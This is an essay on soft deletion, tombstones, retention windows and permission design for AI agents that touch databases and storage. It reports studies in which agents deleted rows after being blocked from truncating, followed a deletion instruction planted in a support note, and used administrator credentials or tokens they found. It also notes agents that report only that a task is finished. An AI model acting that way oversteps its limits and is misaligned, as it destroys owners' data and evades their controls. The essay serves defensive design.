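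People mostly keep deleted_at because they expect to look at the deleted rows. Hall mentions laws that require a company to retain records for a set time (other laws may require it to erase personal data in the same rows). She also mentions products where undo is a routine action, such as restoring a deleted branch on GitHub. A one-line restore is very useful in those products. But she suggests that regular backups or a clearer interface would often meet the same need.

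Marking rows as deleted also preserves records for audits. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a research tool that marks a project, its candidate papers and its logs of language-model use as deleted in one transaction. The logs stay intact for auditors, and background workers check for the mark so that they don't spend money on model calls for a deleted project.

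Dashbit's tutorial recommends using a column to mark rows as deleted when deleted data should stay under the same constraints and foreign keys as live data. For a general trash that holds many types of record, or for auditing alone, Dashbit considers a trigger that copies rows to another table simpler. These essays disagree less than their titles suggest. The column suits a few tables whose users regularly restore things, but it is a poor default for the rest.

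### When an agent writes the SQL

All these authors assume that programmers write the queries and that most queries go through the application. An agent with database access often writes SQL itself, without the library that filters out deleted rows, so it has to infer the organization's convention for marking them from a column name.

An agent that fails to infer the filter can delete live data as well as produce a wrong report. After Ada registers again, the customers table holds two rows with her email address. If the agent is told to remove duplicates, it might reasonably keep the older row, which is hidden, and delete the account she is using. If it issues a real DELETE, the foreign key removes all the orders attached to that account, including any that the application had already hidden.

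There is little direct evidence on how often agents mishandle filters for deleted rows. *BEAVER* (2024), a benchmark of database questions from companies, analyzes 275 incorrect queries from SQL-generation methods. Missing or wrong filters were one of three main kinds of error, but the analysis doesn't count those for deleted rows separately. *EntSQL* (2026), a similar benchmark, notes that companies' queries often depend on knowledge that neither the question nor the database's structure makes explicit.

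In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) tested unwritten rules more directly. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write SQL for changes that could break one of six rules, such as a limit of five students per adviser. Each model wrote five answers for each rule. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers included any check.

When the prompt listed all six rules, 55 of the 60 answers had some kind of check. In 40 answers, a command that broke the rule would change no rows and report no error. Others raised an error but could still fail when two programs wrote at the same time. Kalumin and Deshpande read the SQL but didn't run it. Their rules weren't visible in the database's structure, whereas a deleted_at column is a fairly strong hint, so models probably do better with it than these results suggest. Still, an instruction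 in the prompt evidently doesn't produce the same protection every time.

A real DELETE is also hard to take back. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) examined a tool that lets agents write to a database and found that, in both test cases, the tool committed the change before returning a result. A later ROLLBACK, the SQL command that cancels an open transaction, therefore had no effect.

Limiting an agent's permissions in the standard way doesn't stop it from deleting rows. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small open-weight models on nine database systems with each system's default access. It then tested them with restricted access on the eight systems that have user accounts, basing the restrictions on vendors' advice where it existed. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted accounts couldn't drop or truncate tables but could still delete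 rows.

The restrictions barely changed how often original data was permanently lost. On PostgreSQL this happened in 21 of 432 trials with either kind of access, and on MySQL the number fell from 31 to 29. About half of the PostgreSQL losses with default access came from an instruction to delete cancelled orders, which the researchers had planted in a support note. In another task, the agent had to free disk space, and it deleted rows from a table after the database blocked it from truncating or dropping that table. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Larger models may behave better, but they would still have permission to delete rows.

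### Making the soft path the only one

A convention in the application protects data only from programs that follow it. Kalumin and Deshpande argue that enforcement belongs in the database, because agents generate code for one task and throw it away, while the database outlasts all of it. For the shop, this trigger turns every DELETE on customers into a soft delete:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION hide_customer() RETURNS trigger
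LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now()
    WHERE id = OLD.id AND deleted_at IS NULL;
  UPDATE orders SET deleted_at = now()
    WHERE customer_id = OLD.id AND deleted_at IS NULL;
  RETURN NULL;   -- cancels the real deletion
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER soft_delete BEFORE DELETE ON customers
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION hide_customer();

REVOKE TRUNCATE ON customers, orders FROM agent;
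```

The orders table needs a similar trigger. The last line is necessary because TRUNCATE empties a table without firing row-level triggers. A second DELETE on the same customer does nothing, so the agent can't purge Ada by repeating the command.

The other option is to withhold the permission to delete and let the agent change only the marker:

```sql
REVOKE DELETE, TRUNCATE, UPDATE ON customers, orders FROM agent;
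GRANT UPDATE (deleted_at) ON customers, orders TO agent;
```

Restricting UPDATE to one column matters because an agent with full UPDATE permission could set the total of every order to zero, and deleted_at would not help recover the old totals. But many agents need to edit other columns, so this option suits only some of them.

If an agent runs `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 1`, the result depends on the set-up:

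| Set-up | What happens to Ada's data | Reply to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Convention only | The database permanently deletes her row and orders | DELETE 1 |
| Trigger that marks rows | Her row and orders become hidden | DELETE 0 |
| DELETE permission withheld | Nothing | Permission denied |
| Trigger that copies rows to an archive | Her row and orders leave the live tables, and copies remain | DELETE 1 |

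The reply "DELETE 0" is correct, since the database deleted no rows, but it looks like a failure. Dashbit found that its own rule had the same effect, and that Ecto, its database library, treated the record as missing and raised an error. An agent could misread the reply in the same way and try something more forceful, much as the Railway customer did with a volume already in the trash.

The archive trigger therefore seems the best default of the four for SQL written by agents. The agent doesn't need to know about it, the database's reply is accurate, and no hidden rows remain in the table for a later query to return as live ones. The agent's account should have no direct access to the archive, so the trigger's function has to run with its owner's permissions.

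Each of these protections can be turned off, so it matters who is able to do so. Dashbit disables its rule with an ALTER TABLE command, which only the table's owner can run. Evil Martians made its rule depend on a setting that any connection can turn off for itself in one line, and an agent that inspects the rule will see the setting's name. An agent should therefore never connect as the owner of the tables. It should also have no way to find the password to an account with more privileges, since some of the agents that Kaya and colleagues tested used an administrator's login they found in the data.

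Enforcement in the database also has drawbacks. Triggers slow deletions down a little, and application programmers can easily overlook logic in the database. Evil Martians notes that the default file Rails uses to record a database's structure doesn't support rules or views, so a database rebuilt from that file would lack the protection. But having the application do the archiving isn't obviously safer. One of Alex B's former teams had its application send each deleted record to a separate archiving service, and bugs in the application lost records more than once.

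Neither the marking trigger nor Leach's archive preserves overwritten data, because both respond only to DELETE. But Leach's function copies the row as it was before the change, so a team could also attach it to UPDATE and keep the previous version of every row an agent edits. On a frequently updated table, that archive would grow much faster than one that holds only deleted rows.

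## Tombstones: recording a deletion across copies

The archive tables and triggers in the previous section protect a single database. Many services keep copies of their data on several machines, and a deletion has to reach every copy, including any that are offline at the time. If one machine has a record that two others lack, the record may be new and still being copied to the others, or somebody may have deleted it while the first machine was unreachable. The remaining data is the same in both cases, so the system must also store a marker of the deletion, called a tombstone, to tell them apart.

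### A row that comes back

Cassandra is a database that keeps copies of each row on several machines. Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* explains that the database treats a deletion as an insertion. It writes a marker, called a tombstone, with the time of the deletion, and queries then ignore any older value.

The following example adapts one from AxonOps, which makes management software for Cassandra. Three nodes hold a row for Ada, and node C is offline when an agent deletes her. The deletion still succeeds, because the database is set to require only two of the three nodes to acknowledge it. What happens to Ada depends on when C comes back:

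| Moment | Node A | Node B | Node C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | Ada | Ada | Ada (offline) |
| Just after it | Tombstone | Tombstone | Ada (offline) |
| *If C returns on day 3 and a repair runs* | Tombstone | Tombstone | Tombstone |
| *If C is still offline when the tombstones expire* | Nothing | Nothing | Ada (offline) |
| *C then returns on day 12 and a repair runs* | Ada | Ada | Ada |

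A repair compares the copies and fills in whatever a node lacks. On day 12 it finds Ada's row on C and no record of its deletion on any node, so it copies the row back to A and B. Cassandra's documentation calls such a row a zombie.

Cassandra keeps a tombstone for a grace period, which is still ten days (864,000 seconds) by default and can be set per table. Node C has to receive the tombstone within that period, so coming back online early isn't enough by itself. The Last Pickle's *About Deletes and Tombstones in Cassandra* (2016) therefore tells operators to run a full repair at least once per grace period on any cluster that performs deletions. It describes tombstones as a workaround that hasn't completely solved the problem.

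### What tombstones cost

Cassandra writes changes to new files instead of editing existing ones. A background process called compaction later merges files and drops the values that newer entries have replaced. Compaction can drop a tombstone only after the grace period, and only if the same merge includes every file that might hold older data for that row. Otherwise the old value could resurface from a file the merge left out. An optional setting also makes Cassandra keep the tombstone until a repair has covered the data. That should prevent the zombie in the example, but tombstones will pile up if repairs stop running.

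Reads have to scan past tombstones until compaction removes them. Instaclustr's *Managing Tombstones in Apache Cassandra* shows a log entry for a query that found no live rows and 87,051 tombstones. By default, Cassandra logs a warning when a read scans more than 1,000 tombstones, and the query fails at more than 100,000. An agent that deletes old rows one at a time could therefore break an application's queries even if every deletion was correct. Deleting a whole partition (a group of rows that Cassandra stores together) creates far fewer tombstones.

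### A tombstone is not a backup

The ten-day grace period exists to make the deletion last, not to retain the deleted data. Pythian's *Examining the lifecycle of tombstones in Apache Cassandra* points out that compaction can remove that data during the grace period and leave only the tombstone. The tombstone records that somebody deleted Ada, but her row can be recovered only if its content survives somewhere else.

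Tombstones spread a mistaken deletion to every copy. In the example, an operator who wanted to restore Ada's row should keep node C disconnected from the other two nodes until someone has copied the row from it.

Versioned object storage keeps a deleted file's content as well as a marker recording the deletion. Amazon's S3, a service that stores files under names, can keep every version of a file. When it does, as Iaso (2026) describes in *Extending immutability*, deleting a file adds a delete marker as the newest version, and ordinary requests then behave as if the file were gone. The earlier versions keep their data, so removing the marker restores the file.

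Iaso, who works for S3's competitor Tigris, regards delete markers as an internal detail that S3 should have hidden from its users. Tigris uses a tombstone to record the deletion for other regions and a separate trash to hold the file's metadata (its name, size and the location of its data). The trash entry stops the clean-up process from removing the data, and restoring the file moves the metadata back.

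### Netflix's deletion platform

Netflix has the same problem across several kinds of storage. A record in Cassandra may also have copies in a search index, a cache and backup files. *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix*, by Netflix engineers Arvind and Liu, describes a platform that finds and deletes every copy. Much of the data to be deleted comes from test accounts that Netflix runs in its live systems, and some belongs to former customers.

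The platform works in a cycle:

1. An audit job compares backup copies of the data with a table of identifiers whose data should be gone, and lists the matches. Working from backups spares the live databases.
2. A validation job checks the list again, because the backups may be hours old and somebody may have restored or re-created a record since.
3. A deletion service removes the data from each system, and slows down when a database is busy.
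4. A journal records what the service deleted, when, and which service did it.
5. The next audit picks up anything that remains.

The journal stores the complete deleted records, so it works as both a log and a trash. Netflix keeps these records in cheap storage for 30 days. Arvind explained that problems usually show up within a week and that the rest of the month is a buffer.

Restoring a deleted record with the current timestamp would overwrite any version written since the deletion, because Cassandra keeps whichever value has the latest timestamp. Netflix instead adds one millisecond to the original timestamp. Arvind doesn't specify which timestamp this is, but it is presumably the deletion's, since the restored record has to be newer than the tombstone and older than any later write.

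Netflix also had zombies in the month before the talk, when a configuration error kept Cassandra processes from restarting for more than 24 hours. That was longer than the grace period, which must have been far below the ten-day default, so deleted data reappeared when the node came back. The audits are designed to catch such data, and they can do so even after every tombstone has expired, because the table of identifiers is separate from the database. But if an identifier is in the table by mistake, someone who restores the record also has to correct the table, or the next audit may list the record for deletion again.

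InfoQ's *Netflix Tackles Data Deletion at Scale with Centralized Platform Architecture* reports that the platform has deleted 76.8 billion rows without a data-loss incident. In the talk, however, Liu said 76.8 billion was the number of rows Netflix had identified as deletable. InfoQ also reports over 3 million deletions a day, and at 3 million a day, deleting 76.8 billion rows would take about 70 years. Netflix had audited 125 of the 1,300 datasets it had identified. The safety record is encouraging, but it covers far fewer than 76.8 billion deletions.

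| System | What records the deletion | Where the content survives |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | Tombstone | Old files, until compaction |
| S3 with versioning | Delete marker | Earlier versions |
| Tigris with soft deletion | Tombstone and trash entry | Stored data that the trash entry protects |
| Netflix's platform | Journal entry | The journal itself, for 30 days |

### Who deleted it, and why

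A database's own tombstone records very little about an agent's deletion. The sample in the prerelease version of Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* contains a key, a position in the file and two timestamps. Netflix's journal also records the service responsible. Even that may not identify the agent, because several agents and people can share one account or token, as in the PocketOS incident.

The harness is better placed to record this. It can store which agent made the call, the exact command, the user's instruction and the location of the old content. The reason for the deletion is harder to capture, but the instruction and the preceding tool calls are better evidence of it than the model's own explanation. The agent should not have permission to edit this log.

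*MMLA* (2026), a design for agent memory, requires a different permission for deleting than for writing. Its tombstones record the deleted item's identity and version, the authorization for the deletion, and how long to keep the tombstone. *MMLA* states that a tombstone doesn't show that backups, source documents or other copies are gone.

### When an agent recreates what someone removed

An agent may hold an old copy of something in its working context and write it back after a person has deleted it. Iaso gives an example with two data centres. An agent writes a new version of a file in one at time 15, and a user deletes the file in the other at time 25, before the new version has arrived there. When it arrives, Tigris compares it with the tombstone, rejects it as older and sends the deletion back to the first site. Without the tombstone, there would be no record that the file's name had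 ever been used, and the file would return.

This stops only writes that are older than the deletion. If the agent read the file at time 15 and saved it at time 30, its version would be newer than the deletion and would override it. Cassandra also lets a new write replace a tombstone during the grace period. Timestamps show the order of events, but not whether the agent knew about the deletion.

A conditional write handles this case better. The database applies the change only if the record has not changed since the client last read it. The file has been deleted, so the agent's save fails. Arvind and Liu describe this technique for two clients that try to change the same record at once.

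An agent may recreate a deleted file that it has never read. For example, a coding agent might find that a program refers to a missing configuration file and create one, although a colleague deliberately deleted the original the day before. To catch this, the harness would have to look for a tombstone under that name before allowing the new file. If it found one, it could tell the agent which person deleted the original and ask someone to approve the replacement. This check works only while the tombstone exists. *MMLA* notes that once the system has purged its tombstones, it can't permanently block old items from returning unless a separate ledger of deletions survives. Netflix's table of identifiers serves a similar purpose.

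### Several agents, one set of facts

Agents that work together may each keep a copy of their shared knowledge, and one agent can withdraw a claim while another is still using it. *MELD* (2026) marks such claims as "overruled" or "superseded" and merges the marks with a rule that gives the same result whatever order they arrive in. In one test, several agents gave conflicting marks to four claims, and the final marks were the same for all 200 random orders in which the updates arrived. In another, copies on separate machines disagreed while the network was split and agreed again after it reconnected.

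Agents can agree on a wrong result. If one agent wrongly withdraws a claim, a good merging rule will spread the error to all the others, much as a tombstone spreads a deletion. The group therefore needs a way to trace and reverse the withdrawal. *StateFuse* (2026) keeps each retraction as an explicit operation, records where every claim came from and shows conflicts instead of silently resolving them. Merging only adds operations, so a retraction doesn't overwrite the claim it withdraws.

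### Copies in an agent's memory

Deletion is hardest to trace in an agent's long-term memory, because the agent makes most of the copies. A typical memory system stores conversations, has a model extract facts and summaries from them, and indexes everything with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. If Alice asks the agent to forget her message, deleting the message leaves the code in the summary, the fact and the profile.

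In one experiment, researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations. A mid-sized open model then wrote memories of the conversations, copying 60 of the secrets word for word. After an ordinary deletion of the original messages, someone with access to all the stored files could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets, though in some cases only the topic. Encrypting each message with its own key and destroying that key still left 67 exposed, because the model's copies were encrypted with separate keys.

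The storage software adds more copies. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, a widely used memory system, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) soft-deleted 500 embeddings in the database ChromaDB and found all of them still in its index file. These leftovers are no substitute for a trash, and neither are the deleted rows that remain in an ordinary database.

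#### Requests that never reach the store

Asking the agent to forget something may not delete anything. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put 135 such requests to six memory systems with up to three models each, and also to models that kept the whole conversation in context. No combination passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none. The standard was strict because an agent passed only if trick questions could not recover the information, it still remembered unrelated facts, and it could still learn facts similar to the forgotten ones.

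The failures often had mundane causes. The simplest system had no way to delete anything, so it stored the request to forget alongside the information. Another wrote its notes once and never edited them. LangMem did delete things, but with one of the models it removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address.

An agent can also fail to answer questions about a deleted fact that could still be inferred from its remaining records. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into fictional conversations, each with a trail of ordinary messages that together implied it. Deleting the message that stated a secret, along with everything derived from it, made the agents much less likely to answer questions about it correctly. But when the researchers gave the same model the related records that survived, it worked out 85–99% of the secrets.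 After a model chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, 39–76% were still recoverable, mainly because the search for related messages found only about half of the trail. Every secret had such a trail by design, so these figures don't show how often deleted facts can be inferred in real use.

#### Following the copies

A system can reliably find the copies only if, when it writes each memory, it records which earlier items the model used. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record to withdraw everything that depends on a deleted item, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. Six existing memory systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items in use after a source was deleted or corrected, or went out of date. With withdrawal the figure was zero, but this follows from the design and assumes that the record of sources is complete. After deletions, rebuilding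 recovered only 22.4% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) likewise proposes that when a user deletes a message included in a summary, the summary should be regenerated from the remaining messages. It recommends using summaries sparingly because each one combines many messages.

Ameur and colleagues measured how many memories are lost when deleting a message also deletes everything derived from it. Their system, Linera, derives the key for each memory from the keys of everything the model saw when writing it, so destroying one key makes every memory derived from it unreadable. None of the 71 secrets survived. But if a memory draws on *f* messages and a user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When *p* is 1%, a memory based on four messages has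 a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the memories written from whole sessions and 3.8% of those written from four messages at a time. Rebuilding the lost memories restored the quality of the agent's answers.

Destroying a key can't be undone. That permanence is the purpose of Linera, but it is dangerous if the request was a mistake. The two approaches could be combined by withdrawing the affected memories immediately and destroying the key only when a retention window ends.

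#### Getting a memory back

Few memory systems offer such a window. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that comes close, Kumiho, which keeps old revisions permanently and hides outdated ones from normal searches unless someone asks for them. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) found no soft delete in two other systems, OpenMemory and HippoRAG, and had to leave them out of the tests that needed one.

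*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information, 66 with forgetting it, and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Those 27 cover three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and, most rarely, undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. The survey found no work that measured how often recovery succeeded after stored data had gone wrong, or what it cost. The survey's counts cover research papers, not products, but it found a similar gap in the public documentation it reviewed for commercial assistants. Users can usually view, edit and delete memories, but they can rarely see which other memories came from the one they are about to delete.

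## Retention windows: their length, their cost and who can end them

Any system that keeps deleted data, such as memories, files or database rows, must eventually erase it permanently. A longer retention window gives the owner more time to notice a mistake, but the owner also pays to store everything they deleted on purpose. Even a long window offers little protection if the agent that made the mistake can end it early.

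### A bet on how soon someone notices

Recovery depends on the time to notice a mistake (D) and the time to restore the object (R) adding up to less than the window (W). Nobody knows D in advance, so choosing a window is a bet on how long mistakes tend to go unnoticed. Across many mistakes, the share that owners can recover is a probability:

share recoverable = P(D + R < W)

Suppose, for example, that the total delay averages three days and follows an exponential distribution, so a mistake that has gone unrepaired for a week is no more likely to be repaired in the next day than one just made. A window of W days then allows recovery from a share 1 − e^(−W/3) of mistakes. That is about 49% for a two-day window, like Railway's for deleted volumes, and about 90% for a seven-day window.

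If delays follow this pattern, each further 2.1 days halves the remaining losses, so very long windows look unnecessary. Real delays probably vary more. Google observes that people are likely to notice quickly when a whole database is suddenly empty, but that a gradual loss can take days to attract the right person's attention. The last column of this table therefore keeps the average delay at three days but mixes two kinds of mistake. People notice nine in ten after one day on average, and the rest after an average of 21.

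| Window | Recovered, exponential delays | Recovered, mixed delays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 49% | 79% |
| 7 days | 90% | 93% |
| 14 days | 99% | 95% |
| 30 days | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 60 days | Over 99.9% | 99% |

An owner needs a window of about 14 days to recover 99% of mistakes if discovery delays are exponential, and about 48 days if they are mixed. The average delay alone is therefore a poor guide to window length, and the owner also needs some idea of how late the slowest discoveries come.

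People soon notice when data in daily use is deleted, because something breaks. But someone who opens a folder of tax records once a year may not miss it until long after a 90-day window has closed. Agents can shorten or lengthen the delay before discovery. An agent that reports its own mistake cuts the delay to minutes. If it tidies a hundred folders and reports only that it has finished, the user may find the mistake only by chance.

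Restoring data can also use up much of the window. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a restoration rate of roughly 10 million objects (files) an hour, so restoring a bucket (storage container) of a billion objects takes about four days. With a seven-day window, the bucket's owner has less than three days to notice the loss. If noticing takes three days on average, again with exponential delays, the chance of a complete recovery falls from 90% to about 61%.

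The owner also cannot get more time after discovering the problem, because a longer window applies only to objects deleted after the change. Google Cloud therefore advises owners of very large buckets to choose, before any problem occurs, a window longer than seven days.

### The windows that companies choose

Google's reliability engineers list 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common retention windows for soft deletion. They say the length depends on company policy, the law, storage costs and product pricing. Cloud providers' defaults vary even more. The table below also includes two services that hold encryption keys, Amazon's AWS KMS and Microsoft's Azure Key Vault. Key Vault stores passwords and certificates too.

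| Service | What it protects | Default window | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Storage | Objects and buckets | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off |
| AWS KMS | Encryption keys | 30 days | 7 to 30 days |
| Azure Key Vault | Vaults, keys, passwords and certificates | 90 days | 7 to 90 days |

The longer defaults for keys make sense because a key takes up almost no space and losing it can make a lot of encrypted data unreadable. But a bucket may hold a billion objects, and its owner pays for every day the service keeps them after deletion.

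Google doubts that windows longer than 60 days are worthwhile, because in its experience the majority of account hijackings and data integrity problems are discovered within that time. This evidence is useful but imprecise, since a majority could be 55% or 95%. The hardest cases in Google's review of its own recovery efforts surfaced weeks to months late. Whether another month is worth paying for depends on how many problems are discovered after 60 days and how much harm they do.

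Owners can set different windows for different kinds of copy. Google says many projects compromise by taking quick but expensive local snapshots every few hours and keeping them for a few days. They also make cheaper backups every two days or so and keep those longer. Someone who notices a mistake immediately can quickly restore a recent copy, and someone who notices it a month later can still recover, though more slowly and from an older copy.

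### What a window costs

If users delete data at a steady rate, the amount of deleted data the system holds settles at that rate multiplied by the length of the window. If they delete 10 GB a day and the window is seven days, the system holds 70 GB.

Noer and Roth (2024), in *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, turn this into a bill. Their example is a Google Cloud customer who deletes 100,000 GB in a month and pays $0.02 to store a gigabyte for a month:

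(7 ÷ 30.4375) × 100,000 × $0.02 = $459.96

The figure 30.4375 is the average number of days in a month. If the customer stores 1,000,000 GB in total, soft deletion adds about 2.3% to the storage bill.

That percentage depends on how long objects are kept before deletion. In a steady state, the ratio of deleted data to live data is the retention window divided by the average object's lifetime. This customer deletes a tenth of the data each month, so the average lifetime is ten months, and a seven-day window is 2.3% of that. At the other extreme, Noer and Roth point out that Google bills an object deleted after an hour for that hour plus seven days. Soft deletion makes that object 169 times as expensive to store.

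Coding agents can easily produce data of this second kind. Suppose an agent keeps 2 GB of build files (the output of turning source code into a working program) in a bucket and overwrites them 100 times a day as it rebuilds the program. Google Cloud's soft deletion also keeps overwritten objects, so the agent effectively deletes 200 GB a day.

| | Soft deletion off | 7-day window | 90-day window |
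|---|---|---|---|
| Live build files | 2 GB | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| Deleted build files | None | 1,400 GB | 18,000 GB |
| Storage cost per month | $0.04 | $28.04 | $360.04 |

These figures use the price from Noer and Roth's example. For a single agent, $28 a month is probably tolerable, but a company with a thousand such agents would pay $28,000 a month to protect files that any of them could rebuild.

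Some trash folders limit size instead of time, so an agent that deletes a lot of data also shortens the time other people have to recover their files. If the trash removes the oldest items first, its retention window is roughly its capacity divided by the deletion rate. An agent that sends 200 GB a day to a shared 100 GB trash leaves each item there for only about 12 hours, including photographs that someone else deleted by mistake.

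For both reasons, temporary files need separate treatment. Google Cloud recommends keeping them in buckets with soft deletion turned off. Its examples include query results, staging files, data from workloads that make millions of deletions a day, and anything that people could permanently delete by accident without affecting a live service. It also advises customers to rename an object with the "move" operation, because copying the object and deleting the original would leave a soft-deleted duplicate that the customer pays for.

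This is good advice if someone correctly identifies the temporary files. Noer and Roth suggest that customers first ask how important the data is, what other protection it has and how much protection they can afford. They also describe a script that finds every bucket where soft deletion would raise the cost by more than a chosen percentage, such as 20%, and can change those buckets' settings.

The percentage measures how quickly a bucket's contents change, not how valuable they are. A bucket that holds an agent's build files and the only copy of a report the agent edits all day would exceed almost any threshold. An agent asked to reduce a storage bill might run the script and skip the three questions. It would be safer for a person to decide which buckets are temporary before the agent starts, and to let the agent put its build files only in those.

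### Why Google turned it on and Instaclustr turned it off

When Google Cloud introduced soft deletion for storage in March 2024, it turned the feature on for existing buckets as well as new ones. Google Cloud said that customers in its surveys had put accidental and malicious deletion at the top of their data protection concerns. It expected only a modest effect on most bills, and it expected existing software to keep working because soft-deleted objects are hidden from programs that don't specifically request them.

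The first seven days of storage for deleted objects were free until 31 August 2024, which gave customers about five months to work out the cost and opt out. Customers who did nothing were protected and, from September, were charged for it. Google Cloud sells the extra storage, so it had a financial interest in this default. But the people who most need a trash are often those who haven't thought about deletion, and they wouldn't have turned on an optional feature.

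Instaclustr, which runs databases for its customers, announced that from 28 August 2024 it would disable soft deletion on all the buckets it manages. For most of its products, a rule on each bucket removes backup data after seven days, so customers can already restore deleted data from a backup for a week. When a customer deletes a whole group of database servers, Instaclustr keeps the bucket long enough to allow restoration for seven days.

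Google's soft deletion also applies to objects removed by an automatic rule, so it would have kept every expired backup for another seven days after the first week ended, and customers would have paid for the extra storage. Instaclustr considered this unnecessary.

That seems right for mistakes that customers make in their own databases. But Instaclustr's backups protect a database when someone deletes its contents, whereas Google's soft-deletion window would also have protected the backups themselves. An agent with access to the buckets could delete those backups in one command. Whether the second week is worth paying for therefore depends on who can access the backups, which the announcement doesn't discuss.

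### Who can end the window

In Google Cloud Storage, nobody can purge a soft-deleted object early. According to Google Cloud, users can only list or restore such objects, and automatic cleanup rules don't affect them. An agent that deletes the wrong folder therefore can't go on to empty the trash.

However, someone with permission to edit a bucket can change its policy or turn soft deletion off. The change applies only to later deletions, so the order of two commands makes all the difference:

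- If an agent deletes the objects and then turns soft deletion off, the service still keeps them for the original window.
- If it turns soft deletion off and then deletes the objects, they are gone for good. The change takes up to 30 seconds to take effect.

The second sequence can happen without malice. One agent might turn off soft deletion on Monday to save money, and another might delete the wrong folder on Thursday. Each step could look reasonable to someone who saw only that step.

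Deleting the whole project, which contains a customer's buckets and other resources, also bypasses the protection. Google Cloud warns that customers then can't use soft deletion to restore the project's buckets or objects. The retention window belongs to the bucket, so it doesn't cover deletion of the project.

Microsoft says that Azure Key Vault customers can't turn off soft deletion once it is on, and can set the retention window only when they create the vault. An agent that gains access later therefore can't weaken the policy. But by default, anyone with enough permission can purge a deleted vault or key before the window ends.

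To prevent this, a customer must turn on a separate feature, purge protection. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* compares it to "a recycle bin with a time based lock". Once it is on, neither administrators nor Microsoft can turn it off or purge anything early. The company designed it for malicious insiders who already have powerful accounts. It works equally well against an agent that has such an account and is mistaken about what to delete.

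Such a lock also stops people who have good reasons to purge. Customers can't reuse a deleted vault's name until they recover the vault or the window ends, which could take 90 days. An agent that creates and deletes a test vault under the same name every night would fail on the second night.

AWS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes an encryption key, because deleting one is "destructive and potentially dangerous". Whoever requests the deletion chooses the length, so an agent could shorten the wait from the default 30 days to seven but couldn't skip it. Until the period ends, an authorized user can cancel the deletion with a command described in AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*.

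Nobody can use the key during the waiting period, so any program that still depends on it starts to fail immediately, while the owner can still cancel the deletion. The waiting period thus shortens D as well as providing W. AWS also logs both the deletion request and the deletion itself. Neither feature helps much with a key that protects old backups, which may go unread for the next 30 days.

| Service and setting | Can anyone purge early? | Can anyone weaken the window afterwards? |
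|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Storage | No | Yes, for later deletions, or by deleting the project |
| Azure Key Vault, default | Yes | No |
| Azure Key Vault, purge protection on | No | No |
| AWS KMS | No, the minimum is 7 days | The requester chooses 7 to 30 days each time |

A stricter approach is to prevent the deletion. Google Cloud's Bucket Lock and Object Retention Lock stop anyone from deleting an object until it reaches a set age. If someone deletes it after that, soft deletion keeps it for a further window. A lock suits records that nobody should touch for years, but it would be a nuisance in a working folder, where an agent has to replace files all day.

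### Which powers an agent should lack

An agent that manages files usually needs permission to delete some of them. That permission is fairly safe if the deletion is soft. The dangerous permissions are those that make a soft deletion permanent, and a typical task needs none of them.

The most obvious permission to withhold from an agent is the power to purge. An email assistant has to move messages to the trash, but it rarely has to empty the trash. A timer or a person using a different account can do that. Emptying the trash in Google's services doesn't purge anything immediately, even for a user, and there is little reason to give an agent more power than the user has.

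An agent also shouldn't be able to change the retention policy, including by turning soft deletion off or shortening the window. Nor should it choose the settings for anything it creates, because it may give a new bucket or vault the weakest protection available. Google Cloud lets an organization impose soft-deletion settings on all new buckets, so a project's administrators and their agents don't have to choose them.

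The third is power over whatever contains the protected data. An agent that can't purge an object but can delete the whole project, account or disk can bypass every rule inside it. Similarly, an agent that can write to the place where backups are stored can damage them by mistake.

These limits have to apply to every credential the agent can find, including those its owner didn't mean to give it. The agent in the PocketOS case used a token from an unrelated file. A rule in the prompt, such as "never empty the trash", doesn't remove the agent's ability to empty it.

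Agents can usually keep permission to restore deleted data. An agent that notices its own mistake can then repair it within minutes, before other work comes to depend on the missing data. A bad restore can also do damage, but when a restored object replaces a live one in Google Cloud Storage, the live one becomes soft-deleted, so the owner can reverse the restore too.

Soft-deleted data still takes up space, so an agent told to free space can delete a great deal and see no improvement. It may then look for a stronger command, so the system's reply to a deletion should state how much space it will free and on what date. If the disk is about to fill up, though, someone has to purge the data immediately, which may mean waking them at night. Other purges are urgent because the law requires them or because a file contains a leaked password.

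In those cases, the agent could prepare the request and a person could approve it. Approval gives little protection if people click "yes" without reading. But purges should be much rarer than ordinary deletions, so reviewing them takes less attention than reviewing every command.

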